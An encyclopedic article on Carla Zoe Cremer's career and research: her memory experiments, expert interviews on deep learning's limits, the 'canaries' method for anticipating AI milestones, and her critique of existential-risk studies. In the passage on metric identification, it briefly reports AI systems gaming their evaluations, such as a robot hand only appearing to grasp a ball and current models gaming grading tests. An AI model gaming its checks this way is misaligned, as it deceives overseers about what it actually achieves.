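# Carla Zoe Cremer: career, research on AI and existential risk, and criticism of effective altruism

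## What path did Carla Zoe Cremer's career take?

Carla Zoe Cremer is a researcher who has worked on forecasting artificial intelligence (AI), on methods for studying threats to humanity's survival, and on human memory. Cremer joined the effective altruism movement as a student, held posts at institutes close to it in Cambridge and Oxford, and became one of its best-known internal critics. Much of Cremer's reputation in AI policy rests on three papers from 2021. One used interviews with experts to examine the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. Another, written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, proposed a way to find early warning signs of AI progress. The third, *Democratising Risk*, written with the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp, criticised the study of existential risk, the field in which both worked. Cremer wrote it while on a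 doctoral scholarship from one of the field's leading institutes.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, treats it in *Effective Altruism* as a project rather than a set of moral commitments, so members can in principle disagree about what the good is. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on a wider definition, of permanently losing humanity's future potential. Cremer and Kemp (2024) dispute the wider definition in *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter with the same title as their paper. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority; the strong version holds that it is the overriding one. These ideas fit together easily because, if the future could hold far more people than are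 alive now, even a small cut in the chance of extinction may do more good, by EA's calculations, than helping a great many people today.

In Oxford, this way of thinking was centred at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The institute began in 2005, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Its staff used the term "macrostrategy" for working out which actions today matter most for the long-term future. On the page for FHI's *Research Scholars Programme*, they listed "whether and how intelligence spreads through the universe" as one of macrostrategy's questions. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, when Cremer was partway through her doctorate.

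### Munich, Cambridge and Oxford

On a personal website, Cremer lists studies in Bristol, Munich and Zurich but gives no dates or degrees. During this period or shortly after it, Cremer held a Max Weber stipend for academic excellence and won a research award from LMU Munich, according to *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, a profile on the website of the particle physics laboratory CERN. Cremer was by then a public advocate of effective altruism in Germany, and the magazine *Stern* ran a profile in 2017.

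The first research posts were in Cambridge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a university centre whose staff, as Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, told a parliamentary committee, study and try to reduce risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Cremer was an affiliated researcher there and a visitor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a neighbouring institute for research on the consequences of AI. An undated profile, the Future of Life Institute's *Carla Zoe Cremer*, has both centres as Cremer's place of work and "AI forecasting" as the field. (The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies.)

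Cremer's answers in that profile contrast oddly with the later criticism. Cremer told the interviewer that colleagues in existential risk research welcome initiative and "will not hold you back if you try something new". Cremer's one complaint was that the subject touches so many disciplines that Cremer felt permanently behind on the reading and wanted a better way to make sure researchers were not missing anything. Cremer also thought the field needed people who think in unorthodox ways. Cremer was already worried about what a small field might overlook, but at this stage attributed the problem to the nature of interdisciplinary work.

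Accounts differ on where Cremer worked in 2019 and 2020. A magazine places Cremer at FHI in those years, while the Future of Life Institute's profile lists only the two Cambridge centres. Cremer's titles partly reconcile these accounts, since an affiliate or visitor need not be at an institute full time. CERN's profile, which dates from before the autumn of 2021, also lists a post at FHI and an affiliation with CSER at the same time. Most likely, the positions overlapped for a period and Cremer's main base moved from Cambridge to Oxford before 2021, though no dated source gives the month.

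Cremer joined the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute ran the programme on the theory that people choose better projects once they understand the major considerations that affect the long-term future. Cremer also had a research grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers in that field.

Cremer also did work beyond the three papers in these years. Cremer's list of publications includes advice to the United Nations High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, written with Kemp and five others, and contributions to reports on "epistemic security", roughly a society's capacity to keep its decisions well informed. Cremer also gave talks to the British government's department for digital affairs. By July 2020, Cremer had won a prize on EA's online forum for a critique of the movement, so the public criticism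 began more than a year before the FHI-funded doctorate.

### The doctorate, and AI work alongside it

Cremer was due to start studying computational neuroscience at Oxford in autumn 2021 on an FHI scholarship. *Democratising Risk*, which Cremer and Kemp posted on 28 December 2021, fits that plan. It lists Cremer under both FHI and Oxford's Medical Sciences Division, which houses experimental psychology. In the acknowledgements of *Action in Memory and Memory in Action*, Cremer (2025) thanks FHI for the money and for trusting that the education would eventually benefit everyone, adding, "I still take this mandate seriously."

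Cremer's main thesis supervisor was Chris Summerfield, a cognitive scientist who heads Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Cremer also thanks Matan Mazor as a supervisor. According to the University of Oxford, Mazor studies the "self-model", a simplified picture of one's own thinking and perception that helps a person monitor and control them. The minutes of the Oxford Self-Modelling Group, which centred on Mazor and met from February 2024, list Cremer as a member. Mazor's influence is clear in the later chapters of the thesis, which concern what people know about their own learning.

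Cremer also continued to work on AI. Cremer was a Winter Scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that grew out of FHI. The date is uncertain, but Cremer, while a doctoral student, described the post on the website as a past one. The current scheme gives people three months for a project on AI governance, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*. Cremer also started a journal club on cognitive science and AI safety, and Zurich AI Alignment, a group concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. At the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, Cremer helped run a workshop on multi-agent security, which deals with the dangers that arise when several AI systems interact.

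In the same year, Cremer presented a poster, *Curriculum Effects in 3D Compositional Generalisation*, at the Conference on Computational Cognitive Neuroscience. Compositional generalisation is the ability to recombine familiar parts in new arrangements, and a curriculum, in this literature, is how a teacher or experimenter organises the training. Cremer returned to curricula in the thesis, asking what a learner should be doing when the right answer appears.

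### What Cremer found about action and memory

In the first half of her thesis, Cremer asks how the actions people take while learning change what they remember. In the second half, she asks how people use incomplete memories to guide what they do. Twelve of the fourteen studies are in the first half.

Psychologists have long distinguished memory for facts from memory for how to do things. Cremer describes the classic evidence, a 1980 report by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire that patients with amnesia could learn to read mirror-reversed text but could not remember which words they had read. If the two systems are fully separate, an incidental movement should not affect how well people learn a fact, as long as they see the correct answer. Other psychologists had found reason to doubt this, because participants in their studies better remembered items that appeared where they had chosen to send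 them. But those participants chose their own actions, whereas Cremer prescribed the action in her study.

Cremer recruited participants online. They saw a picture above a grid of sixteen squares and had to learn which square it belonged in. Two squares turned grey, and one of them had a yellow frame. Participants used the arrow keys to steer a blue square to the yellow frame, and the picture then moved to its correct square. The yellow frame always marked the correct square in the "aligned" condition and the wrong one in the "misaligned" condition, where the correct square was always the other grey one. In either condition, anyone who had noticed the pattern knew the answer before moving. After each block of training, participants took tests, and only the tests earned bonus money. They answered with the mouse, so they could not score just by repeating a practised sequence of key presses.

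Cremer estimated the effect with a logistic regression,

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + b_{\text{person}} + b_{\text{block}},$$

in which $x$ marks the condition and the two $b$ terms absorb differences between people and between each person's successive blocks. Raising $e$ to the power $\beta_1$ gives the ratio of the odds of a correct answer in the two conditions. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, $\beta_1$ was 0.90, which makes the odds about two and a half times as high after aligned training. A second experiment with 106 people gave 0.45, and a third with 56, whose sample size Cremer and Summerfield had registered in advance, gave 0.56. The odds ratios there are about 1.6 and 1.75. The direction held each time, although the first estimate was the largest, as first estimates often are.

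Mistakes followed the same pattern. After misaligned training, people who answered wrongly were more likely to pick the square they had steered to. During training, participants in the misaligned condition also took longer routes than they needed, increasingly so as the blocks went on. They passed through the correct square more often on the way to the wrong one, although these detours gained them nothing.

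Some participants, though, may have lost track of which square was correct. To check, Cremer asked them to predict where the feedback would appear. In the second experiment, they predicted equally well in both conditions. In the third, they did worse in the misaligned condition, so Cremer reran the analysis on the 31 people who had predicted correctly more than 90% of the time in both conditions. The effect remained about the same size ($\beta_1 = -0.50$ for misalignment), so confusion is unlikely to be the cause.

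The first three experiments could not show whether aligned training helps memory or misaligned training harms it. Cremer therefore gave 54 people a third condition, in which they clicked on a frame outside the grid and then saw the answer. They remembered about as much as after misaligned training, and less than after aligned training. This suggests that acting on the right answer improves memory, and that acting on a wrong one does little harm compared with just looking.

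The role of the action itself is less clear. In another experiment, 50 people clicked on the framed square and 36 only watched it, pressing the space bar to continue. The gap between aligned and misaligned training looked smaller for the watchers, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.088). Cremer then drew 100 random subsamples with groups of equal size, and the difference was significant in 83 of them. This addresses the unequal group sizes but adds no new participants, and the result is still suggestive at best.

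In a larger, preregistered experiment, Cremer told 128 people that they were playing with a partner. In half of the conditions they steered the blue square themselves, and in the other half they watched a pink one retrace the recorded moves of somebody from the first experiment. Misalignment hurt memory ($\beta_1 = -0.45$), with no significant difference between self and partner. Cremer concludes that students might benefit from alignment even when a skilled teacher performs the action. The finding also counts against the idea that the effect depends on a sense of being in control, which other researchers had proposed to explain their own similar results.

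Attention is still a possible explanation, because a square moving across a grid draws the eye. Cremer tried to vary attention by changing the distance between the two grey squares, which did not change the effect on accuracy, but acknowledges that these controls are not conclusive. A smaller problem is that the follow-up analysis of participants who predicted the feedback better than chance prints the same coefficients as the analysis of the whole sample. Either everyone predicted better than chance or the same numbers were printed twice, so the follow-up adds no support either way.

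The most practical comparison is between alignment and self-testing, one of the best-supported ways to strengthen memory. Cremer showed 35 people one, two, four or eight possible squares and let them choose. People shown one option could not test themselves, because the answer was in front of them, yet they remembered more than with two or more options. Their odds of a correct answer were almost three times as high with one option as with two. One option also produced better memory than the rest in a repeat with 29 people. These results are not enough reason for teachers to abandon quizzes, because participants took the memory test straight after training and self-testing tends to show its advantage after a delay. Cremer suggests repeating the comparison a week later.

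In the second half of the thesis, Cremer had participants discover a spatial rule by clicking, then later re-enact their discovery as though they did not yet know the rule. Cremer compared the original searches with the re-enactments, using measures such as reaction times and the number of clicks. People's behaviour showed subtle traces of the moment they learned the rule, and their re-enactments differed systematically from the original. Cremer treats this as evidence about metacognition, a person's knowledge of their own thinking, and holds that people reconstruct their past ignorance from partial memories, with biases that an experimenter can measure.

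Cremer concludes that action and memory shape each other. To explain how action shapes memory, Cremer favours the explanation that memory for facts and memory for actions support each other when the action lands on the right answer and interfere when it lands elsewhere. The experiments are all behavioural, and Cremer says they reveal little about the neural mechanism, so the work ended up quite different from the computational neuroscience in the original plan.

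Cremer's thesis, *Action in memory and memory in action*, is dated Michaelmas Term 2025, Oxford's autumn term. The university's archive lists the degree as experimental psychology and the deposit date as 20 February 2026. The public record shows no post since the doctorate.

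## What did Cremer's studies of AI expertise find?

Before the doctorate, in 2019 and early 2020, Cremer interviewed researchers about why they disagreed about the future of AI. Cremer published the results in 2021 as *Deep Limitations?* in the journal *Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Cremer and Whittlestone then reused the interviews to try out a way to spot important advances in AI before they affect the public.

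### The trouble with asking experts for dates

Surveys of AI experts usually ask when machines will reach some level of ability. For one widely reported survey, Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences and received 352 responses. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Individual answers ranged from high confidence that this would happen within a decade to a 10% chance of it by the end of the century. Cremer objected that a combined figure hides this spread, and that without the reasons behind each estimate, nobody can tell which estimates are better founded.

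Cremer also thought the surveys had covered too narrow a group. Machine-learning researchers know their own methods, but psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers also study what intelligence is. Grace and colleagues surveyed only conference authors. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, surveyed a wider group, but 107 of the 170 people who named their discipline were computer scientists, and only three came from biology, physiology or neuroscience.

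The last complaint was that experts without training in forecasting tend to predict badly, even in their own field, and worse the further ahead they look. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to rate their own expertise on the survey's questions, and the average was 5.85 on a scale from 0 to 9, but these ratings measure confidence rather than accuracy.

### How Cremer ran the interviews

Cremer interviewed 25 people for 30 to 60 minutes each about the limits of deep learning as a route to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The interviews were semi-structured: Cremer had a list of core questions but let people explain their positions freely, and did not ask when HLMI would arrive. Cremer defined HLMI as algorithms that together perform like average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. No such tests existed, so interviewees could choose which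 abilities to discuss. One question was why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper, which language models now write routinely.

The group comprised eight machine-learning researchers, seven computer scientists specialising in AI, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. It was hardly broader by discipline than the sample Cremer criticised, with 60% from machine learning or computer science, against 63% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. But Cremer got an hour of explanation from each interviewee rather than a number. Most interviewees worked in or around London, Oxford, Cambridge or San Francisco and were already familiar with the idea of HLMI. By Cremer's count, 23 of the 25 were white men; several women, but no men, had declined to take part.

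A skewed sample matters less here than in a poll, because Cremer wanted a variety of arguments and made no claim about how many experts hold each view. The coding is a bigger concern, because Cremer alone conducted the interviews, took the notes and sorted the arguments into themes. When optimists and pessimists cited the same issue to support opposite conclusions, Cremer classed it as an origin of the disagreement. A second person coding the same transcripts might have grouped the arguments differently, and Cremer accepts that the resulting list is subjective.

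### Scale, insight and five open questions

The interviewees named 40 limitations of deep learning. They ranged from adversarial attacks, in which small changes to an input cause a network to make errors, to the lack of conscious perception. Cremer kept each expert's own wording, so some entries probably describe the same problem under different names.

Few people took a firm position on whether deep learning would lead to HLMI, but they leaned towards optimism or pessimism. Optimists thought that researchers might already have found all the basic ideas, and that more data and computing power could produce new skills such as reasoning. One expected "business as usual" with some ingenuity and much more computing. Pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that past successes were weak evidence about future ones, since researchers had worked on the easy problems first. One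 called the optimists' expectation "blind faith unsupported by facts". Both sides agreed that deep learning was useful, and each believed it had taken better account of the uncertainty.

Cremer traced the disagreement to five questions. One is whether neural networks form abstract representations effectively. Optimists were impressed that networks learn useful features of the world without people building them in. Pessimists doubted that these features were abstract, or "disentangled", enough for a network to separate an object's shape from its colour, for example, and recombine them.

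Optimists were encouraged that trained neural networks often do well on examples they have not seen, while pessimists listed generalisation among the skills networks lacked. Both views can be right, because test examples usually resemble the training data and real-world cases often do not. Cremer noticed that experts used "generalisation" and "abstraction" in different senses, so part of this dispute may be about words.

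The question about causal models is whether intelligence needs compact explanations of why things happen, and whether deep learning can produce them in principle and in practice. The optimistic reading is that networks can learn such models or do well enough without them, while the pessimistic reading is that the models are essential and deep learning has no practical way to build them.

On planning, Cremer asked whether a sufficiently complex environment would lead a deep learning system to develop long-term, hierarchical reasoning. Optimists thought planning could plausibly emerge as systems grew. Pessimists rarely believed that scale alone would produce a new skill.

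The fifth question, on intervention, is whether a system must learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and whether deep learning can support that. An optimist can answer that recorded data and simulations are enough, or that networks can also learn by acting. A pessimist thinks that real experience is essential and that deep learning needs too much of it.

The interviews cannot show which limitations are real, how fundamental they are, or which side is more likely to be right. Cremer did not try to settle these questions and wanted researchers to turn the disagreements into experiments. One suggestion was that pessimists set tasks that would change their minds if solved, and optimists try to solve them with deep learning.

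Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues later used the five questions in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) to frame their discussion of whether deep learning is enough. They added a sixth, whether deep learning can learn from only a few examples as people do, and described all six as wide open. They warned that many of their claims about AI's limits could be out of date within a year or two.

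### Did the list of limitations hold up?

The quickest objection came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for arguing that larger neural networks will keep gaining abilities. In an online discussion of the paper, Gwern pointed out that the interviews predated GPT-3, the 2020 language model that persuaded many people that increasing a model's size could greatly improve it. Gwern said some of the quotations were already obsolete, but expected the pessimists to repeat their views "even more loudly and angrily" anyway.

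Cremer replied that the purpose was to let readers engage with the position they did not hold, and that a careful reader should come away less certain. Nobody's view had rested on recent papers alone, so a year of progress could not settle the matter. Cremer added that worldviews nobody could yet falsify had influenced both sides. This describes the interviews fairly, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's research programme. If the views rest on something no experiment can yet check, the proposed tests will change fewer minds than Cremer hoped.

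In 2023, another commenter returned to the discussion and judged that AI had already overcome most of the barriers, giving the ability to build and take apart grammatical sentences as an example. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, notes that breakthroughs can rapidly change what experts believe.

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 provide a harder test. Grammar and reading comprehension are no longer in doubt, since chatbots routinely write fluent prose and answer questions about long documents. Neither is mathematical reasoning, which Cremer and Whittlestone describe as the ability to develop, identify and search for proofs and to follow logical deduction. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous mathematical problems that had long been open. These proofs are also evidence against the older suspicion that language models mostly recall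 their training data, since a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written. In 2024, Leech and colleagues had estimated that memorisation accounted for 20 to 60% of the apparent reasoning on most tasks, judging by how far performance fell on newly made problems.

The list also included long tasks with slow feedback. This limitation has largely disappeared, at least in software. AI agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more and that involves planning, checking and recovering from mistakes.

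Two others are still in dispute. The interviewees doubted that AI could learn efficiently from small amounts of data. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Whether that is efficient depends on whether the original training counts. The other is what Cremer and Whittlestone call metric identification, which means finding a measure of success that a system can maximise only by doing what people intended. Leech and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and a ball, so that it only seemed to have grasped the ball. Models in 2026 are far more capable, but their developers still find them gaming the tests used to grade them.

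The record favours the optimists in the larger dispute but does not fully prove them right. Today's leading systems are still deep neural networks, so those who expected deep learning to stall were wrong. But developers have changed their training methods as well as adding data and computing power, so the results do not show that scale alone was enough.

### Looking for canaries

A list of 40 limitations gives a government little idea of what to watch. Cremer worked on that problem with Jess Whittlestone, who has a doctorate in behavioural science from Warwick and was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Whittlestone later became Head of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, according to the contributor notes for *Artificial Canaries* (2024), a reprint of their paper.

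*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses "canary" to mean a milestone in AI research whose achievement suggests that several others will soon follow. The term comes from the canaries that miners once took underground because bad air affected the birds first. Others had borrowed it before, but Cremer and Whittlestone aimed to develop a procedure for identifying such milestones.

The organisers first choose an event to anticipate, such as HLMI or the automation of a kind of work. Experts then name the milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine-learning researchers where their everyday methods fail, and psychologists which human abilities machines lack, rather than asking for milestones directly, because few people have any expertise in the path to HLMI. The organisers can then restate each limitation as an ability that AI would have to acquire,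 and survey a larger group to check that the list is widely accepted.

Next, the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows connect the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A will allow further progress on B. The group can adopt a stricter meaning, such as that A is necessary for B, and can vote if discussion does not produce agreement.

Finally, the experts look for milestones that many others depend on, shown by an unusually large number of outgoing arrows, or for bottlenecks that must be passed to reach some very important later step. There is no fixed threshold, so the group has to decide how many arrows are enough.

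Cremer and Whittlestone sketch two uses. In one, the organisers would ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. If they said that automated accounts converse badly, progress in a field such as sentiment analysis (the automatic detection of opinions and feelings in text) might serve as a canary for voter manipulation.

The other, on progress towards HLMI, goes further because it starts from Cremer's 25 interviews. The authors turned the limitations into abilities and drew the arrows themselves. They supposed, for example, that a system must be able to form abstract concepts before it can reason about things it cannot observe, and that it needs this in turn to reason about causes. Three canaries came out of the map:

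- representations that allow variable-binding and disentanglement, meaning abstract, separable descriptions of the world to which a system can attach symbols;
- flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, find it again and reuse it in new situations;
- positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that do not appear in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

Flexible memory, for example, has one arrow leading into it, from representation, because a system can store experience efficiently only in compressed form. Five arrows lead out to abilities that depend on memory. A system has to retrieve old information to reinterpret it, to use data that keep changing, and to go on learning over time. It also needs a record of past actions and rewards when the results of an action come late, and earlier observations to compare when it reasons by analogy.

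The choice of canaries depends heavily on who draws the map and how. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, an earlier version of the work, Cremer and Whittlestone identified only two, symbol-like representations and flexible memory. They added the third in the 2021 version without consulting a new group of experts about the arrows. They also combined representation, variable-binding and disentanglement into a single point, which has the outgoing arrows of all three. Each might have looked less important on its own. Counting arrows can also understate the importance of a milestone at the start of a long chain, which may have only one.

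*Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) won the best-paper award at a workshop on evaluating AI progress, held with that year's European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The paper proposed "fuzzy cognitive maps", in which each milestone has a value between 0 and 1 showing how far it is present, and each arrow between milestones can have a weight showing how strong the influence is. A computer can then simulate how progress spreads. Cremer and her co-author left the weights unspecified, and by 2021 they were warning that numbers could give a false sense of certainty on questions as broad as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

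### Warnings for the public

The workshop version addressed researchers and policymakers. The largest addition in the 2021 journal version was a role for the public. Cremer and Whittlestone argue there that a small group of powerful people largely shapes AI's effects, and that those who will live with the effects should have a say. The case for democratic control became central to Cremer's work with Kemp, whom she and Whittlestone thank for comments on their drafts.

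Cremer and Whittlestone's model is participatory technology assessment, in which citizens help to judge a technology through methods such as citizens' juries. People have limited time for this, and asking them about "the future of AI" gives them little that is specific to discuss. A canary would give them a particular development to consider before its consequences arrived. They point to Taiwan, where officials have consulted citizens openly on complicated questions of technology policy, and suggest that AI companies could run similar exercises. Experts would still choose the canaries, and somebody would first have to choose the event the canaries should warn of. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge this gap and suggest that citizens might help to identify the initial concerns.

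The plan also requires enough time between the warning and the event for people to respond. If one breakthrough set off the rest within months, a citizens' jury would hardly have time to meet. The paper acknowledges this problem and proposes adding estimates of timing to the graphs, which would bring back some of the forecasting that Cremer had criticised. It also notes that a good map of what AI lacks could help developers make progress faster.

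They handle uncertainty by setting a low threshold for what counts as a canary, because watching a false canary does less harm than missing a real one. That is sensible for a single canary, but with too many, the method loses its main advantage over existing projects that track AI progress, which is helping people decide where to look first.

The vagueness of the canaries may be a more serious problem. AI agents can now keep notes on their work and search them later. This loosely fits the definition of flexible memory, but a critic could reply that the underlying network has learned nothing. A milestone can't serve as a warning if experts can't agree on whether AI has reached it. In the workshop version, Cremer and Whittlestone had suggested that researchers develop benchmarks for each canary. Without them, the three HLMI canaries are too loosely defined to test.

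Cremer and Whittlestone called the method a prototype and wrote that only a trial could show how accurate it is. They had planned a full study with a broader group of experts, but the published HLMI map was their own work. They repeat the call for a trial in the 2024 reprint, which reports no results from one.

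## What do Cremer and Kemp say is wrong with the study of existential risk?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Luke Kemp questioned experts' idea of what counts as a danger, whereas Cremer and Whittlestone wanted citizens to respond to warnings that experts had chosen. Kemp, an equal co-author, studies the collapse of societies and is a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to KPFA's *Luke Kemp on the History of Societal Collapse* (2026).

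Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody can call an outcome an existential catastrophe without judging which futures are worth having. They say the field's most influential writers made that judgement using values that few people share, then adopted methods that hide those values and favour risky policies. Because nobody knows which moral theory is right and everybody would live with the results, Cremer and Kemp think a much wider group should decide which risks to take. Their argument does not depend on the writers' values being false, and they say they agree with parts of them.

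### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which is based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in going beyond present human biology, perhaps through much longer lives or digital minds. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the total well-being in them, regardless of who has it or when they live.

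The case for putting the future first is largely arithmetic. If $N$ people could live in the future, an action that cuts the chance of extinction by $\Delta p$ saves $N \times \Delta p$ lives in expectation. One low estimate, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth, puts $N$ at $10^{16}$. A cut of one millionth of a percentage point is then worth

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8},$$

or a hundred million lives. Estimates that include happy digital minds across space run as high as $10^{58}$.

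These values shaped the wider definition of existential risk. In Nick Bostrom's version, the potential humanity could lose depends on "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord refers more neutrally to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Cremer and Kemp's clearest example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress. Humanity survives, but under Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a near-term nuclear war that kills everyone. The definition also affects which remedies are acceptable. Someone who only wants to prevent extinction could welcome a permanent ban on advanced AI, but under Bostrom's definition the ban could itself be an existential catastrophe.

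Cremer and Kemp go too far when they say the definition makes the two outcomes morally equivalent. A total utilitarian would much prefer a billion years of good lives to none, even if both fall far short of $10^{58}$ lives.

People in the field also disagree about how dominant the approach is. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers together had 1,046 citations, while one of the few alternative frameworks had 24. But citations measure attention rather than agreement, and the alternative dated only from 2018. A practitioner with five or six years in the field replied online that they had never felt drawn to strong longtermism or transhumanism. They came from hospital safety and public health, and saw extinction as the extreme case of ordinary risk. Cremer and Kemp call the approach an "ideal type", which individual writers may match only in part. That is a reasonable way to describe a school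 of thought, but it makes it hard to test whether the approach is dominant.

### Values that few people share

Some evidence suggests that these values are unusual. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be rarer. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey covered only the association's members, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept its ideas.

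One commenter on EA's online forum questioned whether an unrepresentative field is a problem, arguing that communities with different ethics may just be specialising. Longtermists care unusually strongly about one small field, and other people dominate the many fields that longtermists ignore, so each community may do better by its own standards than if every field had the same mix of people. Another commenter answered that this argument fails when the research leads to policies, such as worldwide surveillance, that place large burdens on everyone else. The first replied that democratic policymaking already involves many other groups.

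Cremer and Kemp tried to show that the field's influence was growing faster than this suggests. The UN Secretary-General had adopted its language in a report, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had cited Ord, and a British think tank was passing the field's advice to the government. Jones and Klemperer (2022) later described Labour for the Long Term, a group with roots in EA that aimed to lobby the Labour Party about long-term risks. These examples don't prove that longtermists control any policy. But while specialisation is a good defence of unusual research interests, it is a weaker defence of advice that governments may act on.

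One could also reply that the values matter less than Cremer and Kemp suppose, because the danger is large enough to worry anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction caused by AI and counts only people alive now. Even so, if mathematicians could lower the probability of such extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This supports Cremer and Kemp's view that people can study extinction without the three pillars. It also suggests that the choice of definition may have little effect on whether AI deserves attention, but a much larger effect on what people would give up to reduce the risk.

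### An ethical claim inside an empirical one

A single probability of existential catastrophe combines the chance that an event kills everyone, which is an empirical question, with the chance that it destroys humanity's potential, which depends on what that potential is. Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century includes collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia, but journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction.

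Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) had already raised concerns in *Existential Risk Assessment* that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative.

Ord leaves open what humanity's "potential" consists of. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential before deciding what it is. They concede that an asteroid strike would remove good options on almost any view, so people can work on such dangers now. That reply fails for choices such as the AI ban, which some people would see as a safeguard and others as the loss of a future they value.

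Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral theories reject. A commenter who agreed with most of the paper thought this would probably be enough to guide policy, but doubted that fixing the vocabulary would solve the field's main problems. The field's vocabulary is still loose. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad".

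### Ranking risks under deep uncertainty

Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp point out that for existential risks both numbers are largely guesses, and that a precise result can make them look scientific. Very large values can also outweigh very low probabilities. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the promised reward is so large that the calculation favours handing over the wallet.

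Researchers usually reply that the risk from AI is much larger than that. Cremer and Kemp answer that this reply covers only AI and leaves the field without a rule for other speculative dangers. They propose a plausibility threshold, but whoever applies it must still judge how likely each danger is. Anyone dividing a budget between dangers makes similar guesses, whether or not they write them down, and critics can at least dispute the ones published as numbers.

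Cremer and Kemp make a stronger case when they criticise the habit of listing separate hazards and asking which could kill everyone. Disaster researchers also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what damage the response might do. For example, one proposal would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had hidden would arrive quickly, on top of the war. The spraying looks harmless on a list of things that could end civilisation because each one is considered separately.

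Such an analysis is difficult because it requires more knowledge than a list of hazards does. Cremer and Kemp themselves argue that society is too complex for anyone to predict which catastrophes would change its long-term course, and note that forecasters struggle to predict economic output even a year ahead. Researchers can use a wider model to find what they have missed without making their rankings any more accurate.

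They also complained that researchers ranked AI above climate change partly because there was less evidence to constrain their stories about it. AI systems are far more capable now than in 2021, so there is much more to study, but any account of how AI would cause extinction still involves conjecture. Some recent work on AI also fits the broader approach Cremer and Kemp wanted. In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discussed how people could gradually lose control as AI made them economically unnecessary, weakened their political influence and reshaped culture, even if every system did what its user asked.

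### Can anyone stop a technology?

If new technologies cause most of the risk, stopping some of them seems an obvious response. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field has neglected this option because its leading writers think technological progress is almost impossible to stop, or do not want to stop it. Ord ranked AI as the greatest danger of the next century, but recommended research into safe AI rather than delaying its development.

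The usual alternative is "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp ask why steering many connected technologies should be easier than banning a few. They cite weather warfare as a precedent for a ban. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have curtailed further research.

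Weather warfare was easy to ban, however, because few people stood to profit from it, whereas companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from AI. A ban also needs nearly every capable country to comply, while a single funder can speed up a vaccine or a safety technique. Forum critics complained that *Democratising Risk* calls the case for differential development "unclear" without setting it out. Cremer and Kemp replied that the idea had too little peer-reviewed support to be a cornerstone of policy. That lack of support is a reason to study both options, but it doesn't show that bans work better.

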